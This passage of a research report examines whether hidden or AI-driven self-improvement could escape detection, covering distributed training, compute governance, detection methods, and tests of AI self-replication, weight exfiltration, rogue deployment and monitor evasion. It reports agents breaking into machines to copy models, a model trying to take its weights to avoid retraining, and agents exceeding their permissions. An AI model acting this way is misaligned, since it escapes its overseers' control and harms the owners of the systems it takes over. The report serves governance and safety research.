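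He also concludes that the resulting models could be as capable as current frontier models, but his quality-adjusted figures make this doubtful. Between the rows for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the cost rises more than 120-fold while quality-adjusted compute only triples. The most expensive run produces a model about as good as one trained efficiently with GPT-4's compute and newer methods. The earlier chip-day example assumed about 24 times GPT-4's compute. Rahman thinks his quality adjustment is too harsh on moderately small models, because developers often choose them to save money on inference. However, the model in the largest run is much more than moderately small, since it is trained on 51 times the efficient amount of data for its size.

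By Rahman's formula, the largest run would also need more than 200 trillion tokens of text, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. He acknowledges that he assumes a supply of tens of trillions of tokens without repetition, more than anyone has collected from the open web. Repeating the data would make the model worse than the table implies.

The largest estimates also depend heavily on extrapolation. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and the simulator applies them to up to 250 times more copies. With more cautious assumptions about sharing a model among eight sites, the estimated quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by about half.

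Hardware failures are probably less of an obstacle. Meta recorded about one per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1, and Rahman describes a method from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that lets training continue when some sites are late or stop working.

Time is more important. Rahman says even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds, but the same hardware would perform only about a quarter of the operations in that time. The 34 sites would still exceed 10^24 FLOP but fall well short of 10^25. A developer in a hurry would have to buy more chips and accept lower efficiency.

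Existing rules are also much looser than the draft agreement. The threshold in the new American export rule, for example, is about 750 H100s. The largest run in the table would need about 100 sites of that size instead of 4,706, and would lose less to averaging and lack of memory.

### What could prevent it

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states.

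| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
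| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

He rejects limits on internet speed because they would have to apply to ordinary households. He thinks traffic monitoring is unpromising because the training needs little bandwidth and most internet traffic is encrypted.

A chip register is more useful because distributed training wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips than it would at a single site and has more purchases to explain. Computers at known locations could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal, since a signal cannot travel faster than light. But current chips do not have this function, and owners could not add it to many of those already in use. A register might therefore miss a large stock of older chips for years.

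Spreading the work out also requires more people to buy, install and repair equipment at each site, and any of them could report the project. Rahman suggests copying the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. For inspections, he cites the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities. Inspecting one site could expose the rest, but a run that tolerates failures would continue without that site, so he recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

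His most original proposal is to require registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. Under a limit on speed alone, a site could hold a model with up to 240 billion parameters. The memory limit would reduce this to about 91 billion, and a developer would then need about five times as many sites to produce a model of the same quality. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost only about 50% more, so the extra sites and staff would probably deter a rich developer more than the added cost.

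Most of these measures work best against a large network and would do much less against the two-site run, which would need only 32 chips and a few people. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably be weaker than existing open-weight models, so a hidden project would have little reason to train one.

### Which parts of self-improvement can be divided

Rahman considers only the main phase of training, because it requires the most communication. This is sensible for estimating whether a developer could train one large model. But a self-improving project also has to run experiments, operate its AI researchers and train its models with reinforcement learning. These tasks are much easier to divide among sites.

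| Part of the work | What the sites exchange | How well it divides |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Code and results | Very well |
| AI researchers at work | Text | Very well, if each site can hold the model |
| Practice for reinforcement learning | Completed attempts and updated models | Well |
| Large trial runs | Updates to a large model | Poorly |
| The final training run | Updates to the largest model | Poorly |

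Small experiments can run at separate sites with little communication between them. One site can test a way of mixing training data while another tests a change to the neural network, and each only has to report its results at the end. TasteVal's research problems, for example, each ran on a single H100. More communication is needed for trials large enough to confirm that an idea works at scale, and for tests of methods for coordinating large clusters.

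AI models working as researchers are also easy to spread across sites, since each copy can work on its own problem. A site with 16 H100s could hold even a trillion-parameter model. If it ran 1,000 of these researchers, each writing 100 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, it would produce just over 3 megabits of text per second, well within the capacity of an ordinary internet connection.

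Dividing one copy of a model among sites works much less well, because every new token has to pass through all of them. BigScience's *Petals*, which splits models across volunteers' machines, produces up to 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 4 with a 180-billion-parameter one. That is fast enough for a conversation but would be very slow for research. Sites too small to hold a strong model would therefore contribute little.

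In reinforcement learning, different sites can make the practice attempts while a central site does the training. The central site has to send out updated models, but it does not have to wait for every machine to receive one, because the other sites can use a slightly outdated copy, often two to five updates old. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines making attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

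### How much this changes the conclusion

If a final training run uses only about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, slow links might not affect most of the work. Suppose a project at one site needs 100 units of computing, 10 of them for the final run. Spreading that run over 34 small sites at Rahman's efficiency of 0.37 would raise its computing needs to 27 units and the project's total to 117. If another 30 of the original 100 units go to large trial runs that lose just as much efficiency, the total rises to about 168.

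Studies that consider only the large run therefore overstate how much self-improvement depends on a single building, but they also leave out most of the computing it needs. At the same proportions, a project that did all the research behind Rahman's run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 150 sites instead of 34, with hardware costing around $130 million, even if dividing the other work caused no losses. A project the size of the chip-day example would need about 25,000 sites with 16 chips each, or about 530 with 750 each, before any losses from distribution.

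The large run also limits how quickly the process can repeat. In Rahman's scenario, one run takes about two years. A project could add sites to finish sooner, but would lose more compute to averaging and expose itself to more potential whistleblowers. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need, and that large companies can adopt them too.

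A hidden project could start with an open-weight model and improve it through reinforcement learning. Almost all of that work could be spread efficiently over many sites, and a rule that counted only the operations in the main phase of training would miss it. It is unclear how far such a model could improve before the project had to train a new one from scratch. INTELLECT-2 is not an encouraging example, since Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though distributed training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

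## Whether an AI system could obtain the compute and access for itself

The hidden projects described so far would have people to sign contracts, install servers and decide what to do when a run fails. An AI system without an operator would have to do all of this itself. METR began studying this possibility in 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the capacity of AI agents to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems in the outside world. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR introduced the term "rogue replication" in 2024 for agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

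Neither term implies that the system gets better at AI research. A system could keep running for years on a few chips without producing a more capable successor.

### From one copy to a research project

Suppose the system runs on a model with a trillion parameters. The table lists what it would need, roughly in order.

| Need | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| A copy of its own weights | 1 terabyte, at 8 bits per parameter |
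| Hardware to run on | At least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each |
| Income or stolen resources | $285,000 to $455,000 a year if it rents those chips |
| Time without interruption | Hours to make a copy, but probably months for a cycle of research |
| Compute to improve | About 40,000 chips for a year for the training run in the earlier chip-day example, or 400,000 including the rest of the research |

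The minimum of 13 chips is based on memory alone, since 1,000 gigabytes divided by 80 gigabytes per chip is 12.5. The real number would be somewhat higher because the chips also have to hold the text the model is working on. The rental cost is based on Air and colleagues' price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s.

In the earlier example, the training run alone would take about 3,000 times as many chips as running the model. That assumes training a new leading model from scratch, and other kinds of improvement could take fewer. Retraining the existing model would still take many more chips than running it. At the earlier figure of 16 bytes per parameter, retraining a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 200 H100s.

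A leading model's own weights may be the hardest thing for it to get. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on their own servers, and an agent that uses the model through the company's interface has no copy. Pan and colleagues point out that METR's original framework did not require an agent to take any weights, since the agent could start more copies of itself by buying more access to the company's model. But the company could then cut the agent off, and the agent could not retrain the model without its weights. An open-weight model avoids both problems but is less capable.

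### What the tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked these abilities the longest. Its paper *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining weights, buying computing power, installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that on 11 of the 20 sets of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

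AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The tasks were simplified, and AISI used simulated payment services and cloud providers where it could. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping access. A real attempt would also have to get through every step without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

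In May 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, published a test in which they instructed agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Pan and colleagues had already reported copying with a 70% success rate, but they had given the agent access to the target computer.

Air and colleagues leave out attempts in which the model refused. The last column puts those attempts back in.

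| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

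The improvement within a year is striking, but the Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves. They installed Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, so the 81% measures Claude's skill at setting up another developer's model. The targets were also easy, because each had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add, and the agents knew which machine to attack.

The copies could make further copies. In one run, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The larger Qwen model was less reliable. Its success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, although the targets differed.

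All of this evidence concerns what a model can do when told to. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not mean a model would try to replicate spontaneously, and Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no such attempt in its evaluations. Other researchers have provoked attempts under special conditions. In one experiment, after researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% otherwise.

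Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took unauthorised actions against outside systems in the summer of 2026. These incidents are good evidence that agents can pursue a goal outside their test for some time. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) reports that the most serious case at AISI lasted 34.5 hours and caused no actual harm. The incidents are much weaker evidence about sustained access to compute, because the testers supplied the computing that ran the agents and could stop them by switching it off. None of these accounts describes an agent that moved its own weights elsewhere and kept running there.

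### Earning the rent

An AI system might obtain compute legitimately by earning the money to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the necessary technology already exists. An agent would sell services online, receive payment in a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, and spend the money on compute. It would keep a reserve for periods of low income, and once its savings passed a set amount, it would rent another machine and start a copy of itself with its own wallet.

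Reported earnings so far are tiny. The paper's example is an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Renting 13 H100s would cost $5,500 to $8,700 a week, of which $200 would cover 2% to 4%. It would come close to covering a single A100, which Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour and which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B. A small model might therefore already be able to pay for its own compute, if it could earn that much every week and had no other costs. Both conditions are doubtful, especially if many copies compete to sell the same thing.

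Buying the machines is less of an obstacle than earning the money. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program, EternalSeedBox, that copies itself onto commercial servers and pays for them in Bitcoin. But it rents virtual private servers, which are shares of ordinary machines and usually come without AI chips. A system that needed hundreds of chips would also have to deal with suppliers that check customers' identities.

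An AI system that ran on stolen machines would not need income to pay for compute. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports a test in which an AI-driven program spread through a network of different kinds of computers and ran on the computing power it took over, so each further machine cost the attacker nothing. Because the program did not depend on a commercial AI service, no company could stop it by refusing its requests. However, the network included small internet-connected devices, which are no use for running a large model, let alone training one.

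### Whether many machines could add up

People who worry most about rogue replication think the number of copies could grow very quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once an AI system can replicate reliably, shutting down servers will no longer stop it, because it could spread across the world's infrastructure and keep improving. Air and colleagues similarly argue that someone would have to find and disable every copy. In their tests, one replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

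Palisade also built a simulator that extends its test results to an unlimited number of targets. At Claude Opus's success rate, it produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade calls this an upper limit. Using Opus's rate also inflates the figure, because the copies would run Qwen and would presumably spread at Qwen's lower rate.

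A population of copies grows only if each one produces more than one other before somebody removes it. A copy needs one or two attempts per success at a success rate of 81%, and about 17 at a rate of 6%. Each attempt requires a new machine that is reachable, poorly defended and equipped with suitable chips. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. They expect the supply of these machines to grow as capable models get smaller and more servers have AI chips, though AI systems could also help defenders repair weaknesses.

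Even at the simulator's upper limit of 13,000 copies, a system would be far behind the laboratories in computing power. If each copy held two H100s, as the larger Qwen model needs, the system would have 26,000 chips. The training run in the chip-day example would take these chips about 18 months, even if they worked as efficiently as chips in one building. Stolen machines would be much less efficient, because they would rely on their owners' internet connections and would drop out as owners noticed the intrusion. If the system lost each chip after 10 days, the run would need about 1.45 million H100s in total, or 7% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

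This argument is strong against a rogue system catching up with the frontier, but weaker against it improving at all. Fully retraining a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 432 gigabytes of memory, which six H100s can hold, and a single AI server often has eight. A rogue system based on a small model could therefore retrain itself on one stolen or rented server. Small experiments and copies of the system working as researchers can also run well across separate sites. But nobody has shown that a model this small could find changes that make its successor a better researcher, and much stronger agents ran out of ideas in METR's NanoGPT test.

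Selection could change a population of AI copies without any training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies better at evading detection or making money would outlast the others. If all the copies have the same weights, they could differ only in their instructions, their tools and the records they keep. The population might become harder to remove, but that would not make it better at AI research.

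The easiest way for a rogue system to become more capable might be to replace itself with a better open-weight model whenever a developer releases one. If the gap in cyber capabilities is a fair guide, it could then stay perhaps six or seven months behind the leading models without doing any research. This would not be self-improvement, because it would depend on other people's progress. The new model might also refuse to take part, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 62% of Palisade's attempts against the first target.

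### Inside a laboratory's own data centre

A system inside an AI laboratory would start with most of what a rogue system outside would have to find, including weights, chips and electricity that the company already pays for. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside laboratories have the same access as a trusted employee to the most sensitive code, data and models.

METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start one. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from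 an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

An AI system might seek compute and access to complete a task, without wanting independence. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that training rewards models for solving problems by any means they can find. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

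METR saw unusually detailed evidence, including the models' private reasoning. But companies could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told, and could redact what they had shared. The conclusions date from early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment late that year.

Training a successor would be far harder to hide than running a single unauthorised copy of a large model. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI had around 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. A copy running on thirteen chips would use about one in 67,000 of them and might go unnoticed. With 1% of the chips, the training run in the chip-day example would take about four and a half years. With 10%, it would take five and a half months, but the company's researchers would be competing for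 the same chips and would probably notice that a tenth of them were unavailable.

Companies may not notice what their AI systems are doing. National Law Review reports that the largest of the summer's incidents involved more than 1,200 agents, and that the developer did not detect what they were doing until one of the targets began tracking the attack. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful behaviours but varied in quality. One of its researchers, standing in for an AI system at Anthropic, defeated some monitors with modest effort. However, monitoring the researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately, and current models need to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to do the same.

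An AI system might not have to divert any chips if it could alter the models its developer was already training. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research under supervision, and a system in that position could influence which ideas reach the next model. Sarma and colleagues raise a version of this risk in which an outsider compromises a research agent and subtly alters the development of future systems. A model with aims of its own might do the same without an outsider. The company would have approved the training run and supplied the chips, and only the changes to the model would be unauthorised.

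## The view that it could be detected

Most proposals for finding hidden self-improvement start with finding the chips. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their co-authors argued in *Computing power and the governance of artificial intelligence* that computing power is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. It is detectable, because a leading developer needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings as large as several football fields. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a public algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in the very few companies that can make the chips.

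The supply chain has changed least since then. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC still makes almost all advanced processors, only ASML makes the lithography machines they require, and three companies make the fast memory. But Google and Huawei design their own AI chips, so Nvidia's sales records are not enough to track all AI chips.

Chips are also still as easy to count, but the count is a poorer guide to what their owner can do, because algorithms have improved and models now gain ability from extra inference. Efforts to deny people access to chips have a mixed record. Smugglers and foreign renters got around American controls for years, and the United States restricted large rentals only in November 2026.

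How easily a computing cluster can be detected depends almost entirely on its size. Sastry and colleagues conceded that an owner might hide even a cluster that uses dozens of megawatts by building it underground or inside another industrial facility. They also warned that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are running there.

### The means of detection

The table compares the main ways to find or identify a site. For methods that apply to single chips, the smallest detectable site is a limit in principle, and an owner who tampers with the chip might avoid detection.

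| Means | What it reveals | Smallest site it would catch | Likely false alarms | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity records | High, steady power use | About 10 megawatts | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | Works if the utility cooperates |
| Satellite images and heat | Construction, cooling equipment, power lines | About 10 megawatts | Other data centres, industrial buildings | Works |
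| Sales records and chip registers | Who owns the chips | One chip, if the register is complete | Lost or broken chips, unreported resale | Sales records work; a full register is a proposal |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | One chip that is online | Slow networks, faulty chips | Designed, and fairly close to use |
| Cloud customers' identities and bills | Who rents how much | A few rented chips | Large jobs with a lawful purpose | Bills work; identity checks are patchy |
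| Network traffic | Data leaving a site | No reliable minimum | Backups and other encrypted traffic | Too weak for searching |
| Reports built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | One chip | Scientific simulations | Mostly designed |
| Inspection | Chips, wiring and records | Any site with a known address | Suspicious sites that turn out to be lawful | Works |
| Whistleblowers | Purpose and organisers | Any site with a willing insider | Mistaken or malicious reports | Works, but unpredictably |

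### Electricity

An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Networking, storage and cooling raise that to roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft agreement by Scher and others, compares the power use of a single H100, 700 watts, to that of an average American home. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts to the power use of 1.5 million homes, which is nearly twice as much per home. The table uses this higher figure.

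| Chips | Power | Equivalent in American homes | Other users of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | 19 | A small business |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 1,200 | A large hospital or cold-storage warehouse |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 12,000 | A factory with a continuous process, such as a paper mill |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 118,000 | A small city |

A data centre's power use hardly changes between day and night, unlike that of most commercial buildings. But many factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 mining sites in the United States alone, and an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit that many places, but at 100 kilowatts there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres, and millions of American businesses have similar loads.

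Training runs of interest can be that small. Ansari reports that BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. He also found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training. A regulator could therefore use power records to choose sites for inspection, as the draft agreement proposes, but would struggle to justify a penalty with them. A developer that generated its own electricity would not appear in a utility's records.

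The same computing power will also need less electricity as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each before cooling. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by late 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. If that is typical, a search that finds every site above 10 megawatts will by then miss sites with nearly three times as much computing power as those it misses today.

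### Satellite images and heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the best thing to look for in satellite images is cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this works well at around 10,000 chips because such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is conspicuous.

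A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. Joshua Clymer's image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit of 10,000 chips depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

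Outside researchers already use news reports, permits and satellite images to find large data centres. When Epoch AI published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, its database covered 13 large American sites found this way, with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of those delivered worldwide. Epoch AI acknowledges, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that sites below 100 megawatts get less attention and could add up to a lot of computing. It can also be unclear who is using a large site. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips in Omaha but labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses them "speculative".

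Images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart. Infrared images can add evidence that a building is in use, because a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day.

A state with enough money might hide even a very large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could feasibly be put under water, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably reveal the construction. The finished site would be much harder to find because its heat would show only in very shallow or calm water, although maintenance visits might reveal its location. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builder could disguise the digging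 as mining. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be nearby.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is actively concealing them. This does not establish that such a site could stay hidden for the years a self-improving project might need.

### Sales records, registers and location

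Records of who bought the chips do not depend on the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million without a known owner. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, more than twice the 400,000 chips in the earlier chip-day example. The untraced chips probably belong to many owners, so a hidden cluster of that size is much less likely than the limit alone suggests.

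A register would give each chip an identity at the factory and record every later transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, an authority would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the system began. This approach would work as well for 16 chips as for 100,000. The difficulty is that millions of chips have already been sold, and smugglers have moved some of them.

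Building permits are a less reliable record. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed confidentiality agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. A national authority could presumably demand the real owner's name, but outside researchers cannot.

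Location checks would time a registered chip's reply to a trusted computer to test whether the chip is where its owner says it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the request can be at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is busy.

Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such computers could do this for under $1 million over several years, and says Nvidia's H100 already has a secure component that might answer the challenges. Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure enough to stop an owner from tampering with the answer. An owner could also keep a chip offline. Its failure to respond would be a reason to investigate, but broken chips would also fail to respond and prompt investigations.

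### Cloud customers' identities and bills

Companies that rent out chips already record which chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable today. Identity checks are less advanced, and would have to identify who really owns or controls a customer.

Under one proposal, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and send a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement, takes about 694,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed in the chip-day example. A customer with 1,000 chips would reach that total in 29 days, while one with 16 chips would need nearly five years.

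The provider could keep this count without looking at the customer's code or data. But the count fails if a customer divides the work among several providers, and the records do not cover anyone who owns their chips. The records are most useful for detecting a project that has money but no data centre of its own.

### Network traffic and reports built into chips

Training in one building produces an enormous amount of network traffic, but almost none of it leaves the building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the outside connection carries only occasional downloads and backups, and that an owner can disconnect the training network from it entirely. Distributed training sends updates between sites, but these are small and easy to hide among other encrypted traffic.

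Chips could instead report their own activity. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and data exchanged with other chips. Ansari considers these the cheapest basis for a metering system but also the weakest, because they are meant for finding faults and an owner may be able to alter the readings.

He describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which deducts from a permitted amount of computing and stops working when that amount reaches zero. Ten thousand circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This second design is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.

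No working prototype of a secure meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop one and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work begun now would therefore take 5.5 to 8 years to have much effect.

A related technique, called attestation, would let a developer prove a fact about a job without revealing the code. The H100 can already produce signed reports about its own software. But as of April 2026, the chip's protected mode did not support jobs that use many chips at once, including all large training runs.

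Even a perfect meter would measure only how much a chip had calculated and perhaps what kind of calculation it was. Its readings would be good evidence that a declared training run had stayed below a limit, but not that AI systems had designed the run.

### Inspectors and insiders

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, trace their connections and compare what they find with the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and others, suggests checking buildings for hidden rooms and asking suppliers of other specialised equipment where it went. The main limits are labour and knowing where to look, because inspectors cannot visit every building that could house chips.

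Whistleblowers can reveal a site's location and also its purpose, which outside measurements cannot show. They are more useful for detecting large projects because more people are involved. A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, network engineers and suppliers, while two people could look after 16 chips.

### Recognising self-improvement in a lawful data centre

A leading laboratory's data centres are easy to find, and many are in the news before they open. It is harder to tell whether the AI systems inside are doing the research.

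Workload classification is an attempt to infer what chips are doing from measurements such as power use, network traffic, memory use and the share of time the processors are busy. The 95% accuracy reported for cooperative cloud providers comes from tests on ten types of AI model. Ansari found no systematic test against customers who disguise their work.

Software that is 95% accurate can still raise many false alarms when AI training is rare. Suppose it classifies both AI training and other work correctly 95% of the time, and that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training. It will flag 95 of those jobs and 495 others, so only about one alarm in six will be correct. A much larger share would be correct at an AI laboratory, where training is common, but training is already known to take place there.

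More importantly, the software identifies the type of work but not who ordered it. A trial run uses the same operations whether a person or an AI system proposed it. An AI system doing research looks like any other inference, and a model writing training code produces much the same power and network readings as one writing code for a customer. To tell who ordered the work, an inspector would need the instructions, the accounts that submitted the jobs, and the records of who approved them.

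Existing rules give inspectors little reason to ask for these. Ansari points out that thresholds based on training compute do not cover inference. Of the 20 ways to govern inference in his later study, 15 already had some basis in commercial products, but none was adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Most would depend on the cooperation of the company running the model.

### Indicators of automated research

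*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over a laboratory's research and whether people can still oversee it. Some are experiments, such as testing AI on research tasks or checking whether a laboratory's monitors would catch an AI system told to sabotage its work. Others track defects in AI-written code, attempts by AI to subvert real research, and gains in compute efficiency. The table lists the indicators most useful for recognising automation in practice.

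| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of compute | Internal inference grows faster than inference for customers | Customer demand and efficiency also change |
| Compute as a share of research spending | The share rises | Chips may cost more, or training runs may be larger |
| Researchers' time | They write less code and review more of AI's work | The company's priorities may have changed |
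| Number of researchers | It falls | People may become more valuable until automation is complete |
| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt its recommendations with few changes | Staff may understate its role |
| Permission lists | AI may start training runs without approval | Written rules may differ from practice |

The spending indicator shows why one number is not enough. It is:

compute share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

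Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers, so compute makes up 67% of the total. That share would rise to 80% if AI replaced half of the researchers, or if the laboratory kept them all and doubled its spending on compute. An outsider would need figures for staff and inference to distinguish the two cases, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together.

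Outsiders can estimate a few of the items on the list. Staff numbers are partly visible on professional networking sites, and financial reports allow rough estimates of how companies divide their compute. Only the developer can report how many chips its AI researchers use, what they may do without approval, how its staff spend their time, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert an experiment. A developer may be reluctant to disclose its division of compute, which is among the most commercially sensitive items, and one that feared government intervention could understate its automation.

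Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations collect some of the data and that governments receive the sensitive parts confidentially. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such access is possible, at least when the company agrees.

Most of the indicators also lag, because they record automation that has already happened. A laboratory might automate nearly everything except the choice of research directions, yet make progress only slightly faster while people remain the bottleneck. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the indicators.

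It is also unclear what reading should cause concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published several measures of this kind without proposing what values should trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but as the dispute over research compute showed, people can agree on the pace and still disagree about how much of it AI caused.

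### Which sizes each side is right about

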